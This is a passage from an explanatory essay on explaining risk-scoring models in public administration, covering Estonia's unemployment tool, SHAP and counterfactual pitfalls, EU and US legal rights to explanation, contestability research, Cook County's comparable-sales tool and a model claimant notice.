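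Since the pilot began in April 2026, the score has also affected whether new jobseekers must attend counselling. About a fifth, those with the best prospects, no longer have to. Daily Baltic's *Unemployed people may no longer need monthly counselling* (2026) describes a bill that would end the monthly requirement more widely and give young people at high risk four sessions a month. As help depends more on predicted risk, it becomes more important that staff don't misread what the prediction is based on.

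### Reading a factor as a cause

Nortal, the company that helped build OTT, writes in *Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund prevents unemployment with artificial intelligence* that the factors "unveil the possible reasons for unemployment". Leinuste lists "deciding on any possible interventions" among the tool's benefits. Both descriptions encourage counsellors to treat an attribution as a cause of unemployment, or even as advice on what to do about it.

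This can go wrong even when the attribution is correct. In an invented example, a training course raises every jobseeker's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, and counsellors sensibly send mostly the people who are hardest to place.

| | Took the course | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to place | 400 people, 40% found work | 100 people, 30% found work |
| Easier to place | 100 people, 80% found work | 400 people, 70% found work |
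| Everyone | 500 people, 48% found work | 500 people, 62% found work |

The model has data on who took the course but not on how hard people are to place, so it predicts 48 percent for those who took the course and 62 percent for those who didn't. The average is 55 percent, so taking the course has a Shapley value of −7 points.

That value would pass fidelity tests. If an analyst removes the course from the record and reruns the model, the score rises by 14 points, as the explanation implies. But a counsellor who concluded that the course harms people's prospects would keep the next client off it and lower that client's prospects by 10 points. A counterfactual explanation would be even worse, because the counsellor would read explicitly that the prediction improves without the course. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk had the same problem in reverse.

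Because completed training affects OTT2's output, its developers need to check for this pattern. More data on how hard people are to place would reduce the problem, but counsellors will always know things about their clients that aren't in the records.

Even when an explanation identifies a real cause of unemployment, it may be a poor guide to what a caseworker should do. Weak Estonian may well keep someone out of work, but the attribution doesn't show whether a language course would help more than a job that needs little Estonian. The people at highest risk also aren't always the ones a service helps most. If counselling raises one person's chance of work from 20 to 22 percent and another's from 50 to 65 percent, the second person gains far more, but a ranking by risk puts the first person ahead.

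To learn which service works for whom, an agency has to offer services at random to some of the people who might benefit, or find a convincing substitute for random assignment. The Estonian service could keep counselling compulsory for a random share of its low-risk group and compare how soon they and the rest of the group find work. Until it has such evidence, the screen should describe a factor as associated with longer unemployment among past clients, and avoid the word "reason".

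### Does a more correct explanation help people understand?

In the course example, people misread a correct explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much understanding suffers when the explanation itself is partly wrong. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. A line belonged to the first class if it had a peak at a certain place and to the second if it had a dip there. The place varied from line to line, and other bumps of similar size hid it, so people had to rely on a coloured band that marked the part of the line the AI had used.

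The band overlapped the true place by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the true place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

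People did little better than guessing when the overlap was 70 percent or less. The difference between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small errors matter. Even with perfect explanations, most people could not describe the rule, and the group seems to have split between those who understood the task well and those who stayed near chance. People's ratings of the explanations matched how well they predicted only when the explanations were fully correct, so staff with poor explanations may be unable to tell that they have misunderstood.

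The participants were not caseworkers, the lines were artificial and there was no real model, so an agency can't use 70 percent as a standard for SHAP. The experiment suggests that fidelity is worth having but doesn't guarantee understanding, so an agency has to test the two separately.

### A trial before deployment

The benefits office could start with closed claims whose true outcomes it knows. Ideally, it would use claims that it chose for review at random, because claims that an old method selected may be unusual. Caseworkers would decide each claim under one of four conditions: the file alone, the file and the score, the file with the score and an explanation, or the file with the score and a placebo explanation. The placebo would put no claimant at risk, because the office has already decided these claims.

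Every caseworker should work under all four conditions, in an order that differs from person to person, so that practice doesn't favour any one condition. The same claim should go to different caseworkers under different conditions. The screens, the time limits and the share of claims with errors should match normal work. Caseworkers should get training and a practice round with feedback, which the fraud analysts did not get.

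The trial has to include claims where the model is wrong, because an explanation earns its place on the screen mainly by helping staff to notice this. At least three kinds of mistake are worth including:

- A wrong entry in the record, such as a mistyped filing date that raises the score. An explanation that lists late filing gives the caseworker a reason to check the date.
- A fact that the model lacks, such as a letter about a stay in hospital. The explanation can't mention it, and might distract the caseworker from finding it.
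- A low score for a claim that does contain an error. A reassuring explanation could lead the caseworker to stop looking.

The office should report results for these claims separately. The invented figures below show why.

| Correct decisions | Score right (80% of claims) | Score wrong (20% of claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and score | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| File, score and explanation | 95% | 30% | 82% |

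The explanation appears to help overall, but only because caseworkers follow the model more often. They catch fewer of its mistakes, even though the office employs them to catch those mistakes. Whether the explanation is worth using depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the claimant and the public, so the office should decide how to weigh those harms before it sees the results.

Such a trial takes a lot of staff time. To detect a rise from 40 to 55 percent in correct decisions on claims with wrong scores, the office would need about 170 reviews of such claims in each condition, by the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect). If a fifth of claims have wrong scores, the four conditions would require 3,400 reviews in total. Twenty caseworkers who spend 12 minutes on each review would need 34 hours apiece, and somewhat more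 if caseworkers differ a lot from each other. Adding extra claims with wrong scores would save time, but too many would change what staff expect, as may have happened with the fraud analysts. A small office could drop the first condition and keep the comparison between the score and the explanation.

Caseworkers should also record what they would do next for the claimant. If those who see an explanation choose different services from those who don't, the office needs separate evidence that these services work better before it counts the change as an improvement.

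If the real explanation does no better than the placebo, the office should not show it to caseworkers, though developers may still use it to find faults. If it does better, the office can move on to live claims and show the explanation for a random half of them. It would then follow both halves long enough to count the errors found, the decisions reversed on appeal and the hours spent.

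## Explaining a decision to the person affected

A caseworker who doubts a score can check the file, but the claimant usually has only the agency's letter, and has to work out from it whether the agency had the facts right and what to do next. European law and American constitutional rules both give people some rights to this information, though neither requires a list of SHAP values.

### What the law asks for

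The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under Article 22, such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the decision. Public bodies will more often rely on an authorizing law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences of the decision.

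Agencies often reply that a caseworker makes the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that defence in December 2023, in a case where a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The Court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision by producing the score if the lender draws strongly on it. For a benefits office, the practical test is how often caseworkers depart from the score. A separate question is whether selection for a review affects someone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The answer is clearer when payments stop than when an officer makes a phone call.

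In February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

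Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision was not fully automated. When an organization makes a significant adverse decision about someone based on a high-risk system's output, that person can ask it to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits and whether to reclaim them, so a model that selects claims for review probably falls under the Act. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that this excludes consumer credit, which has its own directive.

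Claimants probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027, although a court could disagree. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed part of it. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to high-risk uses such as benefits only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is formally already in force. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part. Public authorities may have even longer to bring existing systems into line. The original Act gave them until August 2030, and that date is still a milestone in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank.

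American due process applies to a decision whatever technology is used to make it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a welfare agency to give people its reasons and a chance to rebut them before stopping their benefits. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards against the burden on the government. In 2017, a federal judge in Houston let teachers pursue a claim over secret performance scores because they had no way to check the calculation. The year before, however, Wisconsin's highest court had allowed a judge to consider a secret COMPAS score. Górski notes that the courts accepted the secrecy where the decision also had a separate rationale.

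### Would a list of SHAP values do?

| Rule | What the person can get | What a list of SHAP values leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An intelligible account of how the process used their data | Whether different data would have changed the result |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human review, a hearing for their side, a way to contest | The facts on file and the route to a reviewer |
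| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The system's role and anything the caseworker added |
| US due process | Notice of the reasons and a fair chance to rebut them | The evidence and the benefit rule behind the decision |

A SHAP list comes closest to satisfying the GDPR's right to information, because interventional values describe how the model used the person's data. It still fails the test the Court suggested, because the same SHAP value can appear whether reporting sooner would have lowered or raised the score, as the two lateness models showed earlier. An office that wants to tell a claimant what score different data would have produced has to run the model again with that data.

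Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, judged SHAP more favourably. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, decided which properties each article of the AI Act demands, and averaged the ratings for those properties. For Article 86, SHAP scored 1.0 for faithfulness to the model, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, averaging 0.80 overall. Anchors came second with 0.68.

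These scores are weaker evidence than their two decimal places suggest. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers revised them all. They checked that the ranking held under small changes to the legal weights, but they did not test changes to the ratings, which depend more on judgement. SHAP got the top rating for crediting only inputs that matter, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP credited the late filer's move, which was irrelevant.

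Counterfactuals had a similar problem. The study's counterfactual method, DiCE, works out at 0.67 for Article 86 because it was rated 1 for stability, as it can give different answers on each run. An exact search through a tree ensemble does not have this fault. With SHAP's stability rating of 4 and DiCE's other ratings, it would also score 0.80.

None of the rated properties measures whether an explanation describes the system's role in the procedure, which is the first thing Article 86 requires. No method that analyzes only the model could describe that role. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance and that a method also needs documentation and human oversight. Their ranking can help a developer choose a tool, but an agency should not cite it to justify sending claimants a SHAP chart.

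### Reasons for the score and reasons for the decision

Górski thinks that even a good technical explanation is the wrong thing to give people. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. We expect a judge to defend a verdict with the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to publish the moods and hunches that led to it. A bank that tells a customer "your age contributed 40 percent to the refusal" describes part of a calculation without defending the refusal.

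Górski compares a score with expert evidence. A Polish court may follow an expert almost every time, but it can't justify its judgment by saying that the expert decided. Dutch officials did something close to this in the childcare benefits scandal when they relied on an opaque risk tool because the "computer said so".

The supporting evidence is suggestive but narrow. Górski cites studies, including some of his own, in which lawyers did not know how to interpret LIME and SHAP output. In at least one of them, the output was text with highlighted passages, which is weak evidence of how a claimant would read a short list of facts from their own file.

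A bigger difficulty is that an agency can write a plausible justification for almost any decision. Suppose the office selects the late filer's claim because of the filing date, but the letter says that the office checks claims after a change of address. The reason sounds sensible because the claimant has moved, but it isn't why the office selected the claim. The claimant could spend a week collecting proof of the new address without affecting the score. Górski suggests that language models constrained by logical rules could draft justifications, which would make it more important to test each stated reason against the scoring model.

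When the office uses a model to select a claim for review, the claimant needs a faithful account of how the model selected it. If an officer later decides that the claimant was overpaid, the letter should give the facts and the benefit rule behind that decision. It should leave out the model's score, because a 60 percent risk of an error is a reason to look at a claim but not evidence of what this claimant earned.

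### What an odd explanation proves

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people contest decisions. A person who is given a reason that makes no sense could use it to show that the model is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that such a reason is usually not enough proof.

In one example from the German Credit data, a single deep decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The tree was right 68 percent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 70 percent of the time. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, meaning that asking for more counted in the applicant's favor. The applicant would be right to find this absurd, but the refusal may still have been correct, and the mistake could instead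 be approving people who ask for 1,382.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with a small artificial model. Their example can be restated with a lender who approves anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying. Each applicant has a savings index between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals the index. But the estimate from the lender's model rises to 100 percent at an index of 0.5 and then falls.

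| Savings index | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 49% | 98% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual explanation that someone at 0.26 would have got the loan. Two people so alike should get the same answer. In this case both should be refused, and the model's error is that it would approve the person at 0.26.

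At 0.60, LIME correctly shows that the model lowers its estimate as savings rise. The model has this backwards, but the approval is right. At 0.55, an anchor (a rule that is enough to determine the model's decision) is that everyone between 0.26 and 0.74 gets a loan. This conflicts with the sound rule that people below 0.5 should not, but the decision for this applicant is again right. In each case the person has found a real error in the model, but it affects somebody with a nearby value.

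The argument also depends on the person's intuition being correct, and that intuition may be wrong. A lender can properly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

Such explanations can still be useful for contesting decisions. An error close to someone's own case is a fair reason to ask for a review, even if most models have errors somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave out ethical objections. If changing only the sex on a file changes the decision, the person has strong grounds for complaint without having to prove which of the two decisions was correct.

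### Wrong data and missing evidence

Showing that the agency had the facts wrong is much more powerful. Suppose the claimant has a receipt showing that the income report arrived on time, and the model would not have flagged the claim with the correct date. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the agency can hardly object, because it would have to argue that its own model gives the wrong answer on correct data.

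Errors of this kind are common. A system may still list an old job, count a debt twice or attach a court record to the wrong person with the same name. People can find these errors only if they see the values the model used, and they can tell which errors matter only if they can try other values. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose letting people run the model on a limited number of altered records. A counterfactual is useful here because it shows the claimant which entry to check first. If the office ranks claims and reviews the top 500, it must also say whether the corrected score would have fallen below the cut-off that quarter.

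A claimant may instead accept that the recorded facts are correct but say that the model lacks an important one, such as a hospital stay that explains the late report. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts. They prove that a decision rule using the extra facts makes no more mistakes on average than one that ignores them, provided both rules are based on the true probabilities.

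No office has such a rule for hospital letters, so an officer has to judge how much the letter matters, and the claimant has to explain it. The theorem supports a duty to read the letter but doesn't determine what the officer should conclude. The duty matters most when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about the person, because the missing facts could then make the most difference.

### When near-equal models disagree about a person

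The remaining ground is that other, equally defensible models would have led to a different decision. Suppose the office repeats its whole model-building process 100 times, making new arbitrary choices each time, and 70 of the models flag the claimant while 30 do not.

For a fixed threshold and a given set of recorded facts, either flagging this claimant is right or it is wrong. If it is right, the 30 models that don't flag are mistaken. If it is wrong, the 70 that do are mistaken. So whichever is true,

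chance that a randomly drawn model errs on this person ≥ min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

Nobody has to know the right answer to use this result, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the office's actual decision is wrong.

The office has one model, which flagged the claimant, so the model is wrong only if flagging was wrong. The bound doesn't give the probability of that. If other evidence makes the office 90 percent sure that flagging is right, the chance that the decision is wrong is 10 percent, while the chance that a randomly drawn model would be wrong is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34. Both numbers are correct, and the second satisfies the bound. Freiesleben and colleagues don't make this distinction clear when they describe the result as a lower bound on the probability that "a decision" is contestable.

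The bound is also the same whether or not most of the models would flag the claimant. A claimant whom only 30 of the 100 models would flag gets 0.30 too, but has a much better argument, because most of the models would not flag them.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The recorded facts are correct.
- The models come at random from the same process that produced the office's own, and nobody has a good reason to think that the office's model is better than the rest.
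- "Errs" means departing from the decision that the true risk, given the recorded facts, would justify. A claimant with a true risk of 55 percent and a perfectly accurate claim is rightly flagged by this standard.
- The shares are known exactly. With 100 models, 30 percent is an estimate that could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

The second assumption makes it easiest for an agency to mislead people, even by accident. An office that kept XGBoost's default settings and varied only the random seed would find that all 100 copies agree. It has to vary the choices it actually made arbitrarily, such as the depth of the trees or the sample of past claims. Freiesleben and colleagues also advise drawing the models without looking at the individual's data, so that nobody can pick a set that happens to agree.

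They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this information, along with their own data, some trial runs of the model and the chance to submit new evidence. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment gives some support for trial runs, because it refers to how different data would have changed the result. Neither of the two EU rulings mentions near-equal models, so a claimant demanding a count of them would be asking a court to go further than those rulings.

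### Comparable sales in Cook County

Homeowners in Cook County, Illinois, get an explanation based on other people's cases. *model-res-avm* (2023), the county assessor's public documentation of its model, describes the office's move to a tree ensemble. Until 2017 the office valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township. In 2019 and 2020 it used either regression or boosting in each township, and in 2021 it switched to a single LightGBM model for the whole county.

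The office had also tried regularized linear models, random forests, two other boosting programs and small neural networks. LightGBM was consistently the most accurate on test sales and trained nearly twice as fast as the others. It also handled categories such as neighbourhood and roof type directly. The office listed "relatively difficult to explain" among LightGBM's drawbacks.

The office calculates SHAP values for every home it values, but its staff concluded that they "aren't intuitive to the average person". Owners instead asked which comparable sales the office had used to value their property. A boosted model doesn't pick out a few comparable sales, so the staff looked for a way to recover some from its trees.

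Homes that end in the same leaf have passed the same tests. With one tree the results are poor. In the office's example, which uses sales from Ames, Iowa, a house built in 1997 shares a leaf with one from 1959, and the staff remark that an appraiser would probably laugh. Adding trees separates such homes, but with ten trees no past sale matches the house in every one. The method therefore uses the proportion of matches:

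similarity = (number of trees in which both homes reach the same leaf) ÷ (number of trees)

The table lists the five sales closest to the 1997 house. The matches come from the leaf values in the example because the office's tally differs from them.

| House | Living area (sq ft) | Built | Sale price | Trees with a shared leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House being valued | 1,629 | 1997 | $189,900 | – |
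| A | 1,604 | 1998 | $195,500 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 1,661 | 1998 | $224,900 | 8 of 10 |
| C | 1,571 | 1993 | $178,000 | 8 of 10 |
| D | 1,652 | 1994 | $203,135 | 7 of 10 |
| E | 1,675 | 1959 | $173,000 | 5 of 10 |

An advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide how many square feet equal one year of age. The trees test the facts that help predict prices, so differences in those facts separate two homes.

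The Cook County Assessor's Office turned the idea into a public tool in September 2025. Its launch announcement, *Does Location Really Matter* (2025), explains that the model's code was already public but that reading it took a sophisticated understanding of programming and machine learning. An owner can now enter a property number and see the five most significant sales, a map and the data the model used, including the home's size and age, its school district, airport noise and flood risk. The tool also scores which data mattered most.

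Comparable sales give owners something they can check. An owner may know that one of the five homes had a new kitchen, or notice that the office has recorded a bathroom that does not exist. The bathroom error is the better basis for a challenge, for the reason Freiesleben and colleagues give, because it is in the owner's own record. A neighbour's lower valuation may only mean that the neighbour's home is undervalued. Property tax is a partial exception, because Illinois law requires uniform assessment, so an owner can also appeal because similar homes have lower assessments.

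Listing five sales can also mislead the owner about how the model works. An owner who averaged the five prices in the table would get about $194,900, while the ten trees together value the house at about $199,000, and might conclude that the office had made a mistake. A random forest's estimate is a weighted average of past sales, with more weight on homes that share many leaves with the house being valued. A boosted model's estimate has no such simple link to past sales, because its later trees correct the errors of earlier ones.

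In this simple version of the score, a tree that moves the price by $10,000 also counts no more than one that moves it by $600. The documentation says the model's list of comparable sales follows the published method only loosely, so the real tool may weight the trees differently.

Comparables are similar only in the features that the model uses. If no input describes the roof, a home with a rotten roof can match a sound one in every tree. A list of five sales also cannot reveal a pattern across the county. If the model valued cheap homes too high and expensive ones too low, each owner's list could still look reasonable.

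The figure shown may not be the final value either. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Home Value Report* warns that the Office's analysts review the model's values by neighbourhood and may change them, and that staff do not use the tool to review appeals. A separately elected Board of Review can then change the assessment again, and the Cook County Assessor's Office (2025) says that it must accept the Board's figures. The report openly explains only one step in the process, but an owner who wants to appeal needs to know what happened in the later ones.

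The office describes its method as "relatively intuitive", but reports no test of whether it helps owners understand their valuations better. The office could test this fairly easily by planting a mistake in a sample record, showing some owners the five sales and others a SHAP chart, and comparing how many in each group find the mistake.

A benefits office can't copy the tool, because benefit files, unlike house sales, aren't public. Showing the late filer five similar claimants would expose those claimants' circumstances. The office can instead use group figures, such as the share of past late filers whose claims contained an error, as long as the groups are large enough that no individual can be identified.

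### A notice for the late filer

A useful notice to the late filer would cover only the selection and leave any decision about money to a separate letter. It would describe the facts on file in words, without attributions or log-odds. Before sending it, the office should rerun the model to confirm each statement about what would have changed the score, and store the model version with the file so that a reviewer can repeat the check.

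Some agencies will worry that such a letter teaches people how to avoid a review. This is not a problem when the letter names late filing, because the office wants people to file on time. When the input is something like a pattern of bank transfers, the law may let the office wait until the review is over to name it.

The notice below uses invented dates and deadlines and assumes that the office flags scores of 0.5 or more. It includes the number of near-equal models and an explanation of how the claimant can use that number, without converting it into a probability.

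> We are checking your claim. We have not decided anything yet, and we will keep paying you while we check. A computer program scores claims by comparing them with past ones. Your score was 60 out of 100, and we check every claim that scores 50 or more. Among past claims with a late income report, about 60 in 100 contained an error and about 40 did not. The score does not show that you did anything wrong, and the officer who checks your claim may not use it as evidence. According to the records the program used, your income report was due on 1 October and arrived on 19 October, and you moved on 12 September. The program did not use your letters or our notes of your calls. If your report had arrived on time, your score would have been 20 and the program would not have chosen your claim. Your move made no difference. Sending your next report on time will lower your next score. If a date is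 wrong, you can send us anything that shows the right one, such as a receipt or a screenshot. We will correct the record, run the program again and tell you the new result within ten working days. If there was a reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay or a problem with our website, please tell us. The program cannot take this into account, but the officer must. If you think we should not have chosen your claim, you can call the number above and ask for a review by someone who has not worked on it. That person can stop the check. We also tested 100 other versions of the program that are about as accurate, and 30 of them would not have chosen you. You can ask the reviewer to consider this. An officer will look at your claim by 30 November. If we decide to change your payments, we will write to you first with the facts and the rule we relied on, and tell you how to appeal. You will not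 need to prove that the program was wrong.
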